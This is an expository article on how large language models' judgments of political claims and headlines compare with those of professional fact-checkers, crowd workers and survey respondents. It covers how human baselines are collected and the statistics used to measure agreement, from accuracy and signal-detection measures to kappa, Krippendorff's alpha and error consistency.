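# How large language models' judgments of misinformation compare with human judgments

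## What is being compared when a model and a person judge a claim

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on these models. When a user asks one of them whether a politician's statement is accurate, it usually gives a verdict and some reasons. Journalists, research volunteers and ordinary readers judge the same kinds of statement. A truthfulness judgment is a person's or model's verdict on whether a claim, headline or source is true, false or somewhere in between. A growing body of research compares the judgments of models and people.

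People already use chatbots as fact-checkers. On the social network X, a user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's own chatbot, typically answers within seconds (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, sent to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People also use chatbots this way outside X. In the survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents worldwide used AI chatbots for news each week, and a third of those users asked them how reliable a news source was.

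Researchers are also interested because many studies of misinformation depend on annotators, people paid to label statements one by one, and this work takes time and money. Choi, Young and Ferrara, in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, note that social scientists increasingly use language models as proxies for human judgment. La Barbera, Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *Impersonating the Crowd*, describe two possible benefits. A model as accurate as a crowd of annotators could replace the crowd at lower cost. One that also reproduced the crowd's disagreements and biases would let researchers run experiments on public opinion without recruiting participants.

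### Models and their access to evidence

A model's parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts. Model size is usually given as the number of parameters, in billions (B). The training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. A model with a June cutoff has learned nothing about a speech given that August, so it can judge a claim about the speech only from older knowledge or from documents that someone supplies.

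After this first training, developers usually add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests and suitable answers so that it carries out requests instead of merely continuing a text. Model names often indicate both size and tuning. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the six models in the study by La Barbera and colleagues, has 8 billion parameters and went through instruction tuning. A reasoning model also works through intermediate steps before answering. These steps may help with a claim that has several parts, but on their own they do not add new evidence.

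Evidence has to come from somewhere, and researchers distinguish three arrangements:

- In closed-book judging, the model works only from what it learned in training, with no search and no documents.
- With web search, the model sends queries to a search engine and draws on whatever pages come back, good or bad.
- With curated retrieval, software picks passages from a chosen collection, such as an archive of fact-checks, and places them in front of the model along with the claim.

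The conditions under which a model and a person judge a claim matter as much to a comparison as the choice of model. A model without access to outside sources and a person with a search engine are doing different tasks, even if both choose the same label.

### One claim, three judges

On March 16, 2014, Florida Governor Rick Scott tweeted, "Florida ranks first in the nation for access to free prekindergarten." The claim is short and concerns a published ranking, and a professional fact-checker looked into it within the week.

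That fact-checker worked for PolitiFact, a US website that rates the accuracy of political statements. For *Rick Scott says Florida’s VPK is No. 1 in the country*, Sherman (2014) had the tweet, its date and its setting. Scott was about to run for re-election and had just visited a science museum to promote the state's prekindergarten funding. The main evidence was a yearbook from the National Institute for Early Education Research, a Rutgers University unit that compares state preschool programmes. The institute ranked Florida first for access, with 79% of eligible four-year-olds in the programme in 2011–12, and 35th for spending. It also found that the state met only three of ten quality benchmarks. Sherman interviewed six people, including the institute's director, a state spokeswoman and a former federal education official who dismissed the benchmarks as the opinion of an advocacy group.

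A PolitiFact reporter may look up almost anything. Holan (2022), in *PolitiFact’s checklist for thorough fact-checking*, lists the usual steps: ask the speaker for evidence, look for earlier fact-checks, try several search engines, go into databases behind paywalls, consult experts with differing views, and use books and libraries. The reporter then recommends one of six ratings, and a panel of at least three editors decides. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, gives the definitions in force at the time:

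- True: the statement is accurate and leaves out nothing significant.
- Mostly True: it is accurate but needs clarification or more information.
- Half True: it is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context.
- Mostly False: it has an element of truth but ignores critical facts that would change the impression.
- False: it is not accurate.
- Pants on Fire: it is not accurate and makes a ridiculous claim.

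PolitiFact rated Scott's tweet Mostly True. Sherman found the statement accurate and noted that Scott had been careful to mention only access. The tweet missed the top rating because the rest of the yearbook might leave a reader with a less flattering picture of the programme. The choice between True and Mostly True therefore depended on missing context, and two people who accept every figure in the article could still disagree about it. PolitiFact allows for such disagreement, and Adair writes that "reasonable people can reach different conclusions about a claim".

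The next judge is a crowd worker, someone who does small online tasks for pay. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) uses the Florida claim as its example of a PolitiFact statement. Workers in the study see the statement, the speaker's name and the year. They may search the web, but only through the researchers' own search engine, which removes pages from the sites that hold the expert verdicts. This excludes Sherman's article, but not necessarily the Rutgers yearbook. For each answer, workers must give the address of a web page that supports it. The whole job is much lighter than four days of reporting. It covers eleven statements, including two test items with obvious answers, and pays $1.50.

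Each version of the task gives workers a different scale. One group chooses negative, in-between or positive. Another uses PolitiFact's six levels, with "Lie" in place of "Pants on Fire" because the researchers thought it clearer. A third group moves a slider from 0 to 100. Ten workers judge each statement on each scale, and the researchers must then combine each set of ten answers into one verdict.

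The language model is given less information than either of them, at least in the plainest set-up. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) prints the exact wording of its prompts. The prompts list PolitiFact's six ratings with their definitions, instruct the model to act as a fact-checker, and give the speaker's name and the claim, but no date. The missing date matters for the Florida tweet, because a state's place in an annual ranking can change and PolitiFact rates a statement on the information available when the speaker made it. The model must return a label and a short justification, and it can choose a seventh label, "Not enough information", which neither PolitiFact's scale nor the crowd workers' scales include.

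The same researchers also ran models with web search and with curated retrieval. With web search, a model might find Sherman's article, which Roitero and colleagues deliberately kept from their workers. For curated retrieval, DeVerna and colleagues built a collection of summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the model the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim. Each summary ends with PolitiFact's verdict, so if the software picks the right one for the Florida tweet, the model is given the words "Mostly True" before it answers. This fairly tests whether a model can use an archive of fact-checks, but it is a poor test of whether the model could have reached the verdict without one.

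Even when a model judges a claim closed-book, it may have already learned the professional verdict in training, either from Sherman's article, which has been on the open web since 2014, or from pages that repeat its conclusion. Developers collect much of their training text from the web.

### Three questions in one

"Does the model match humans?" sounds like one question. It contains three, and each has its own standard of comparison.

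*Is the model right?* A model is right if its verdict matches the facts. In the Florida case, the relevant fact is whether the state led the country in access to free prekindergarten. People who ask a chatbot about a rumour mostly want to know whether it is true. Researchers can seldom check thousands of claims directly, so they use a reference verdict, the label that a study treats as correct, which usually comes from a professional fact-checker.

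*Does the model give the professionals' verdict?* The standard here is the verdict of an institution with its own rules about context, timing and burden of proof. An organisation that wants software to extend the work of its fact-checkers needs a model that reaches the verdicts they would. Studies normally take their reference verdicts from professionals, so they can easily report agreement with fact-checkers as if it were accuracy. The two mostly coincide for plain factual claims but differ when the rating depends on emphasis or omission. For example, a model that answered "True" to the Florida tweet would be right about the ranking but would not match PolitiFact's verdict.

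Whether that counts as an error also depends on the scale. La Barbera and colleagues combine the six ratings into two, so that True, Mostly True and Half True all count as true. A model that confuses "True" with "Mostly True" is therefore wrong on the six-level scale but not on theirs.

To test whether a model judges claims as ordinary people do, researchers need a human baseline, meaning judgments by people on the same items that the model judged. When those people are not professional fact-checkers, it is called a lay baseline. Survey respondents and crowd workers both supply lay baselines, though a paid worker with a search engine judges claims under different conditions from someone scrolling on a phone. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for the public needs its judgments to match the public's even when people believe false claims or doubt true ones. Matching the majority may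 not be enough. If six workers in ten call a claim true and four call it false, a model that answers "true" ten times matches the majority but doesn't reproduce the disagreement.

The table shows how the answers can separate. It assumes a claim that is in fact false, and only two possible verdicts.

| Case | Fact-checker | Most of the public | Model | Is the model right? | Does it give the professionals' verdict? | Does it judge as the public does? |
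|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, public wrong | False | True | False | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public right, model wrong | False | False | True | No | No | No |
| Both wrong together | False | True | True | No | No | Yes |
| Fact-checker wrong, model and public right | True | False | False | Yes | No | Yes |

A model whose judgments often fall in the top row is a good fact-checker but a poor stand-in for the public. One whose judgments often fall in the third row repeats popular mistakes, so it is useless for checking a rumour but may be useful for studying why rumours spread. Cases in the last row should be uncommon if the fact-checkers are good, but a study that uses their verdicts as its reference would record each such case as an error by both the model and the public.

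The same table could start from a true claim. Wack and Warren separate two kinds of misperception: believing an inaccurate post and doubting an accurate one. Two judges can make the same number of mistakes and still disagree often on individual claims, if one mostly believes false claims and the other mostly doubts true ones.

A more accurate model can agree with the public less often than a less accurate one. Suppose 100 claims each have two possible verdicts, and the majority of the public is right on 70 of them. A model that is right on all 100 agrees with the public on 70. A model that is right on 70 might agree with the public on all 100, if both are wrong on the same 30 claims, or on as few as 40, if it is wrong on 30 different ones. These last two models have the same accuracy, so some researchers also measure error consistency, which is how far two judges are right and wrong on the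 same items beyond what would be expected from their accuracies alone. On a six-level scale, two judges can also both be wrong and still disagree. If the reference verdict is "Half True", one may answer "True" and the other "Pants on Fire".

These comparisons cover only verdicts, and a model and a person can reach the same verdict in different ways. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026) that models can match human answers by following patterns in language, where people would draw on their knowledge of events and of the source. He also claims that models cannot represent truth at all. Comparing verdicts cannot settle that claim, but his narrower point holds even if it is wrong. For example, a crowd worker may rate the Florida claim "mostly true" after finding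 the Rutgers yearbook, while a model may give the same rating because the label appeared at the end of a summary.

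## How human baselines are collected

Researchers collect human verdicts mainly from professional fact-checkers, paid crowd workers, trained annotators and survey respondents. These groups have very different amounts of evidence and time, so a model's judgments can appear close to human judgments in one study and far from them in another.

| Baseline | Who judges | What they see | How answers become a verdict | What it is good for |
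|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional verdicts | Journalists and their editors | Anything they can find, including interviews | Discussion until they agree | Reference verdicts |
| Paid crowd | Online workers, often about ten per claim | The claim, the speaker, the year and usually search results | An average or a majority vote | Careful lay judgments |
| Trained annotators | People who have learned written labelling rules | Often a fixed set of documents | Usually one or a few labels per item | Large sets of consistent labels |
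| Survey test | A sample of the public | Usually a headline alone | No single verdict: a score per person and a percentage per headline | Quick judgments by ordinary readers |

### Professional verdicts

PolitiFact's online archive holds more than 25,000 rated claims, which researchers can copy for free along with their ratings. The archive gives one final label per claim. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, describes how professionals often revise their assessments until they reach a consensus. The published rating doesn't show whether the editors agreed at once or hesitated between, for example, Half True and Mostly False. Those two ratings fall on opposite sides when researchers reduce the scale to true and false, so a model that chooses the rejected rating counts as wrong. The thesis mentions a proposal by Ceci and Williams to pair fact-checkers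 from different political backgrounds. If such pairs also published their separate ratings, researchers could see where experts disagree.

Labels also vary over time and between organisations. PolitiFact called its "Mostly False" rating "Barely True" until 2011, and older data may use the old name. RMIT ABC Fact Check, a partnership between an Australian university and the national broadcaster, has used verdicts such as "Checks Out", "Not The Full Story" and "Overstated". Researchers group these verdicts as true, in-between or false, so they have to decide where "Overstated" belongs before comparing it with a model's judgment.

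Fact-checkers look for statements that may interest a large audience rather than choosing at random, and few people need a check on a claim that nobody doubts. A baseline built on PolitiFact's archive therefore measures how people judge disputed claims, mostly from US politics. It is weak evidence of how they would judge everything in a day's news.

NewsGuard, a US company, rates whole news sites instead of single claims. Its journalists assess each site against nine criteria, such as whether it corrects its errors, and add up the points for a score out of 100. One rating covers thousands of articles, which makes it a convenient reference for studies that ask models how reliable a source is. It is less useful for judging a single article, because even careful outlets sometimes publish false claims, and much of what careless outlets publish is true.

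### Paid crowds

The crowd experiment by Roitero and colleagues, which supplied the Florida example, has become a template for later studies. The researchers took 120 PolitiFact statements, 20 for each of the six ratings. Each worker judged six of them, one per rating. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale, so each scale had 200 workers and 1,200 judgments. Workers also judged three Australian statements, answered questions about their age, income and politics, and completed three short reasoning puzzles.

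La Barbera and colleagues later used three sets of 1,200 judgments to test whether models can imitate individual workers. Two come from the 2020 experiment and cover the same statements, made between 2007 and 2015. Workers judged them on the six-level scale in one set and on the 0–100 slider in the other. The third comes from *Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues, 2024) and covers 120 statements from 2022, judged on the six-level scale.

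To combine ten workers' ratings of a claim into one, the researchers number the six possible ratings from 0 (Pants on Fire) to 5 (True) and usually take the mean. Suppose the workers rate the Florida claim 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The mean is 3.2, which is closest to Half True. The most common answer is 4 (Mostly True), which matches PolitiFact's rating. To get a true-or-false verdict, the researchers split the scale at its midpoint, 2.5. Both the mean and the most common answer are above 2.5, so the claim counts as true either way.

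The two methods can also give opposite verdicts. If six workers answer Half True (3) and four answer Pants on Fire (0), the mean is 1.8, so the crowd's verdict is "false" even though most workers chose a rating on the true side.

Strictly speaking, a mean makes sense only if the ratings are equally far apart, and nobody has shown that the step from Pants on Fire to False equals the step from Half True to Mostly True. Soprano acknowledges this but prefers the mean because it matched the experts best in his comparisons. The choice depends partly on what counts as a match. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, found that when workers had full web pages to read, majority voting gave the exact PolitiFact rating for 42% of statements, compared with 33% for the mean. The mean made fewer large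 mistakes, with an average squared error of 1.65 compared with 1.81 for majority voting.

Slider answers also need a cutoff between true and false. La Barbera and colleagues count an answer of 50 or more as true. Soprano reports that 23% of all slider answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100, so this rule counts some workers who may have been undecided as having called the claim true. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, an average exactly at the midpoint was counted as false.

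To pass the attention checks, workers had to rate an obviously false test item below an obviously true one and spend at least two seconds on each statement. These checks were lenient, but of those who started the task on the six-level scale, 14% failed them, 52% gave up and 33% completed the task. On the slider, 22% failed and 25% completed it. The choice of scale therefore affects who ends up in the baseline as well as what they answer.

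The researchers' filtered search engine still returned other fact-checkers' sites. Workers cited Wikipedia and YouTube most often, but 8–9% of the links came from FactCheck, a fact-checking site. Soprano also reports a later experiment on COVID-19 claims, in which the fact-checking site Snopes was the most cited source, at 12%. A baseline that researchers call "lay" may therefore partly repeat other fact-checkers' conclusions.

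Reading evidence seems to be weakly linked to better answers. In the COVID-19 experiment, workers who copied text from their chosen page into their written reasons came slightly closer to the expert ratings than workers who did not. The form of the evidence may matter less. In their 2025 experiment, Roitero and colleagues gave one group of 100 workers full web pages and another group summaries written by the language model Llama 3 8B. Individual workers in both groups chose the exact PolitiFact rating 31% of the time. Every worker in these experiments could consult evidence, so the results don't show how well they would have done from memory.

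### How closely crowds match the experts

Individual workers are unreliable on a six-level scale. In the COVID-19 experiment, 100 workers judged 60 statements from early 2020, again with ten judgments per statement. When Soprano grouped the results by workers' political outlook, the groups chose the exact expert rating between 13% and 21% of the time. Random guessing among six labels would give about 17%. Workers also agreed little with each other in the 2020 political experiment, where their agreement scores ranged from 0.066 to 0.131 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

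The crowd's averages did better, tending to rise with the expert rating in both experiments, although workers could not separate Pants on Fire from False. Those two ratings differ only in whether the claim is ridiculous, so this failure may have little to do with accuracy. The averages for neighbouring ratings generally did not differ by more than chance could explain. When Soprano merged the six expert ratings into two groups, the crowd's averages separated them clearly. This supports using crowds to sort true claims from false ones, but not to reproduce PolitiFact's finer distinctions.

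Even the two-level results vary widely. La Barbera and colleagues give the crowd's accuracy as 0.62 for the 2020 six-level set, 0.68 for the slider set and 0.82 for the 2022 set. Different workers judged the same statements in the first two sets, so the scale alone may not explain the gap between them.

The higher figure came from an attempt to improve the task. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), which used one of the earlier designs, had workers judge 11 statements and answer nine questions about each, 99 answers in all. The 2024 team cut the statements to eight, including two checks, and showed the steps one at a time. It also chose recent claims and recruited through Prolific, a platform with a better reputation for data quality than Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two-level accuracy rose to 0.817, from 0.571 and 0.580 in the two studies the team set out to improve, and completion rose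 to 73%. The researchers made all these changes together and did not try to determine which mattered most.

Agreement with the experts grew as the study added workers, and levelled off at eight to ten. Democrats alone reached an accuracy of 0.758, independents 0.761 and Republicans 0.654, all below the crowd as a whole. A study that recruits only one kind of person, or only five workers per claim, will therefore probably compare the model with a lower human baseline.

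The usual argument for crowds comes from contests to guess the weight of an ox, in which some people guess too high, others guess too low, and the errors cancel. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* describes the appeal of ordinary users as fact-checkers, who could cover far more claims and may be harder to accuse of partisanship, but warns that judging misinformation is a different kind of task. One reason is that crowd workers tend to overrate truthfulness, and adding more workers does not cancel errors that go in the same direction.

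### Trained annotators

Some projects need more labels than professional fact-checkers can supply and more consistency than a crowd offers, so they train a smaller group to apply written rules. A well-known example is FEVER, which Soprano describes and which contains about 185,000 statements. Annotators wrote the statements by altering sentences from Wikipedia, often changing their meaning. The annotators who then verified each statement did not know which sentence it came from. They labeled it "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info", and for the first two they marked the sentences that justified the choice.

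Checking statements against Wikipedia gives researchers a clear record of the evidence behind each label, but the label only describes how the statement relates to Wikipedia. A model that knows of an error in Wikipedia could correctly disagree with the annotators. Training annotators also makes them less typical of the public, since the rules replace some of their own habits of judgment. Researchers sometimes recruit annotators with relevant skills instead of general crowd workers. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* cites a study of climate-change claims that collected credibility ratings from both crowd workers and students of journalism or media, and compared both with experts' ratings.

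### Survey tests

In the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST), people see 20 headlines, ten real and ten false, without a source or a picture, and decide whether each is real or fake. According to Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022) in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, the test's developers took real headlines from reputable news sources and generated false ones with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They then dropped headlines whose political slant distorted the measurement, with the help of statistical tests. Each person gets a score for real headlines, one for false headlines, and one for discernment, the ability to tell the two apart. More than 8,000 people took part in the validation experiments, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*.

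In April 2023 the polling company YouGov gave the test to 1,516 US adults and weighted the results to match the population. On average, respondents classified 13 of the 20 headlines correctly, and they did about equally well on real and false ones. Among the real headlines, 20% of respondents wrongly judged the easiest one, about Republicans' views of Donald Trump's conduct, to be false, and 39% misjudged the hardest, about attitudes towards the European Union. Among the false headlines, 46% judged "Government Officials Have Manipulated Stock Prices to Hide Scandals" to be real.

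The test counts that last headline as fake because a model invented it. No fact-checker had to establish that such a thing has never happened, so a respondent could lose a point for believing, perhaps reasonably, that an official somewhere once did this.

Small details of the poll's design also affect the result. YouGov altered three headlines slightly, counted skipped questions as wrong, and gave no dates for the headlines. One real headline, from 2018, reported that America was less respected globally. In 2023, when Joe Biden was president, 82% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats called it real. YouGov suggests that people may have read it as criticism of a Democratic president. A model that identifies the headline as one from 2018 would be judging it in a different context.

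Two further problems affect a language model's score on this test. First, the score could partly reflect style, because a language model wrote the false headlines and people wrote the real ones. Another model might identify the false headlines by traces of machine-written text, or it might mistake them for real ones because it rates machine-written sentences as especially plausible. Second, the headlines are public. Roozenbeek and colleagues print the full list in an appendix, YouGov quotes many of them with the answers, and Cambridge invites anyone to take the test online. A model may therefore have learned the answers in training, while most survey respondents see the headlines for the first time. A model that scores 19 out of 20 has done better than the average American on this test, but its score alone cannot show that it is better at recognising false headlines it has never seen.

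### How the set-up moves the baseline

**Wording and scale.** Roozenbeek and colleagues gave the MIST to 2,622 people in eight versions. Some people rated how accurate, reliable, trustworthy or manipulative each headline was, and others said whether it was real or fake. The scales had two, six or seven points. Most differences between versions were small, which makes it easier to compare studies. However, people who chose between real and fake scored higher on discernment and on real headlines, though not on false ones. Scoring may explain part of this gap, because someone who gives a real headline 5 out of 7 for accuracy gets two thirds of a point, while someone who answers "real" gets a full point. A model that answers yes or no may therefore score higher than people who use a seven-point scale, even if its judgment is no better.

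The share of true items in a test affects accuracy when people have a truth bias, the tendency to call items true whether or not they are. Suppose a person accepts 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones. With equal numbers of each, as in the MIST, this person is right 60% of the time. With the same judgment, accuracy rises to 76% if 90% of the claims are true and falls to 44% if only 10% are. In the PolitiFact crowd sets, half of the statements count as true because Half True is counted as true. If researchers counted it as false, only a third would.

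**Time.** The MIST takes less than two minutes, or about six seconds per headline. In the COVID-19 experiment, workers spent an average of 299 seconds on their first statement and 180 on their last, with no clear loss of quality. These crowd studies set a minimum time to catch careless workers, but no tight deadline. Among people who took the MIST at their own pace, Roozenbeek and colleagues found almost no relation between speed and discernment. A strict limit could still have an effect, especially on a task that requires searching.

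Crowd workers can paste a claim into a chatbot and submit its verdict as their own. The researcher would then unknowingly be comparing one model with another. Agreement between the "humans" and the model would probably rise, and the "human" answers would vary less. The usual checks offer little protection, since a chatbot can answer an obvious test question and a worker can easily meet a two-second minimum response time. Workers took shortcuts even before ChatGPT existed. In the COVID-19 experiment of 2020, 48% of workers justified their verdicts only with text copied from web pages.

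The date of collection therefore matters. The 2020 crowd sets predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Some or all of the workers in the 2024 study may have had access to it, since they judged statements from 2022 and the researchers submitted their article in July 2023. Logs of pasted text and time spent can suggest that a worker used a chatbot, but they cannot prove it. Some researchers use a model openly, as Roitero and colleagues did when they had Llama 3 write the evidence summaries. Judgments made with those summaries are suitable for studying summaries, but they would make a poor independent baseline for Llama 3.

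### What a study has to report

Recent guidance on AI evaluation covers many of these points, though not specifically for misinformation. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend that people and models get the same instructions, answer format and tools, and that test items stay private. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions under imperfect rules, nearly meets the first recommendation. Seven workers judged each of its 1,200 scenarios with the same instructions as the models, and only the answer format differed.

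Burnell and colleagues also propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This suits their purpose of measuring ability, but is less suitable for a study of public opinion, because the public includes people who left school earlier.

Two reporting standards add detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds the checks on the reference labels, including how well raters agreed, and the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers. For truthfulness judgments, a usable report would include at least the following:

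- who judged, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and how many dropped out or failed the checks;
- where the claims came from, when people made them, what share counts as true, and whether the answers are public;
- what the people and the model could each see, including dates, speakers, search results and any blocked sites;
- the exact question, the scale and any time limit, for both people and model;
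- how the researchers combined answers, where they cut the scale, and what they did with ties, skipped questions and refusals;
- whose verdict served as the reference, and how often experts disagreed, if anyone recorded it;
- when the researchers collected the judgments, and what they did to discourage or detect chatbot use;
- the individual answers as well as the averages, because ten workers who all answer 3 and ten who split between 1 and 5 have the same mean.

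## How agreement and divergence are measured

After people and a model judge the same claims, researchers calculate how closely their verdicts agree. The choice of measure matters because the same verdicts can look close on one measure and far apart on another.

Suppose a model and a crowd of people judge the same 100 claims, 50 true and 50 false. Each claim gets a verdict of "true" or "false" from the model and another from the crowd, whose verdict is its majority answer.

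| Judge (invented figures) | True claims called "true" | False claims called "true" | All claims called "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Model | 22 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 24 of 100 |
| Both on the same claim | 20 | 1 | 21 |

### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of claims. Out of 50 true and 50 false claims, people correctly accept 40 true ones and reject 30 false ones, while the model correctly accepts 22 and rejects 48. Both are 70% accurate, but 20 of the people's 30 mistakes are believing false claims, while 28 of the model's 30 are rejecting true ones.

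Accuracy is also a poor guide when one verdict is rare. If 90 of 100 claims were false, a judge that called everything false would be 90% accurate. Macro F1 corrects for this by giving each category equal weight. For each category, researchers calculate

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the label ÷ (all uses of the label + all items that should have it)

and then average the results. The judge that always answers "false" scores 0.95 for false claims and 0 for true ones, so its macro F1 is only 0.47. In the invented example, people have a macro F1 of 0.70 and the model 0.68.

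With PolitiFact's ratings as the reference verdicts, both measures show whether the model gives the professionals' verdict, and only indirectly whether it is right.

### Discernment and response threshold

Truth bias, the share of all claims that a judge calls true, is 60% for people and 24% for the model. Like accuracy, it depends on what share of the claims are actually true. If 90% were true, the same people would call 76% of them true without being any more trusting.

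Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception under uncertainty, assumes that each claim seems to a judge to have a certain amount of support, usually more if the claim is true. The judge answers "true" when this support passes a threshold. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists reasons a person may believe a false claim: a poor ability to tell true from false, a low threshold, and "myside bias", which is a lower threshold for claims that suit one's own side.

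Two formulas measure a judge's ability and threshold separately. H is the share of true claims that the judge calls true, and F is the share of false claims that it calls true. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0. The value of c is positive when a judge leans towards answering "false" and negative when the judge leans towards "true".

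- For people, H is 0.80 and F is 0.40, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29.
- For the model, H is 0.44 and F is 0.04, which gives a d′ of 1.60 and a c of +0.95.

The model is better than people at telling true claims from false ones, but its threshold for answering "true" is much higher. If it kept its d′ and used the people's threshold, it would call about 86% of true claims and 31% of false ones true, compared with 80% and 40% for people. Its accuracy would rise from 70% to 78%. A gap between a model and people can therefore come partly from a difference in threshold rather than a lack of knowledge.

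That calculation assumes that apparent support varies as much among true claims as among false ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found otherwise in a related task. He gave trivia questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured support by the probability each model assigned to its own answer. Support varied less among wrong answers than among right ones, with a spread estimated at 0.52 to 0.84 times as large. If that ratio were 0.6 for false and true claims in the invented example, the model would accept only 77% of true claims when it accepted 40% of false ones, and people would do slightly better.

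Cacioli also tested whether temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, changes only the threshold. It changed discernment as well, so a developer may be unable to adjust a model's caution alone.

Researchers can avoid the assumption about spread by collecting graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. They can then calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1.

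Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, used both AUC and c in a survey of 19,037 people in 19 countries, who rated ten statements about the war in Ukraine. The average AUC was 0.66 both for statements that favoured Russia and for statements against it, so respondents were about equally good at telling true from false in either case. But the average c was 0.66 for statements that favoured Russia and 0.04 for those against it, which means respondents were much more inclined to reject the ones that favoured Russia.

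Three details can change these figures or their meaning:

- **The sign of c.** It depends on which answer the researchers count as the signal. Gehle and colleagues chose "true", so a positive c means scepticism. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, false items are the signal, and a c of −0.23 means that readers leaned towards "false".
- **Rates of 0 or 1.** These make z infinite. A common correction adds half an answer to the count and one to the total, so a model that accepts none of 50 false claims gets an F of about 1%.
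- **Unsure answers.** *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, left "Not sure" answers out of d′. Leaving out a model's "Not enough information" answers could flatter the model if it gives them mostly on hard claims.

### Agreement between two judges

None of the measures so far compares verdicts claim by claim. In the invented example, people and the model both say "true" on 21 claims and "false" on 37, so they agree on 58 of 100. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa removes it:

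kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each gave "true" and "false" as often as they do now, but at random. Here it is 0.60 × 0.24 + 0.40 × 0.76, or about 0.45, and kappa is 0.24. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) repeats a common convention that counts kappa values of 0.21–0.40 as fair agreement, 0.41–0.60 as moderate and 0.61–0.80 as substantial.

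Kappa has a lower maximum when people and the model use different thresholds for calling a claim true. Even if people agreed with all 24 of the model's "true" verdicts, kappa would reach only 0.35, because people would still call another 36 claims true.

Judges may also use the same labels differently. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 29 rating tasks, using up to 100 examples per task to learn which human label best matched each of a model's labels. In one medical task, models tended to answer "non-serious" where a nurse had chosen "not medical". Translating the labels raised agreement from 6–11% to 68–80% without changing the models. However, a translation that turns most answers into the most common human label can raise raw percentages like these without making the model better at distinguishing cases.

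Krippendorff's alpha has a similar purpose to kappa, but it can handle more than two judges, missing answers and ordered scales:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa estimates chance agreement from each judge's own share of "true" answers, while alpha estimates it from everyone's pooled answers. In the invented example, 84 of the 200 pooled verdicts are "true", which gives an expected disagreement of 0.49. The observed disagreement is 0.42, so alpha is 0.14. Alpha is lower than kappa because pooling counts the difference in threshold as disagreement. A kappa from one study is therefore not directly comparable with an alpha from another.

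For graded ratings, researchers often use rank correlation, which measures whether two judges put claims in the same order. One version is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of claims in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If a model gave every claim half the crowd's score on a 0–100 slider, tau would be 1, even though the model would rate no claims above 50. Tau therefore doesn't measure the threshold. Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, and a version of tau that adjusts for them gives 0.32 in the invented example.

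People's rankings also depend on the rating scale. When Soprano compared crowd ratings of the same PolitiFact statements on different scales, the rank correlation (tau) was only about 0.4. A model that uses one scale can hardly be expected to match the order people produce on another.

Error consistency asks whether two judges make their mistakes on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare people with image-recognition programs. The observed overlap is the share of items on which both judges are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the overlap expected by chance is

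expected overlap = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

and error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap).

In the invented example, both judges are right on 49 of the 100 claims and both are wrong on 9, an overlap of 0.58. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would be expected to have the same overlap if their errors were unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), so error consistency is 0. Kappa was 0.24 for the same verdicts because its chance term does not account for which claims are true.

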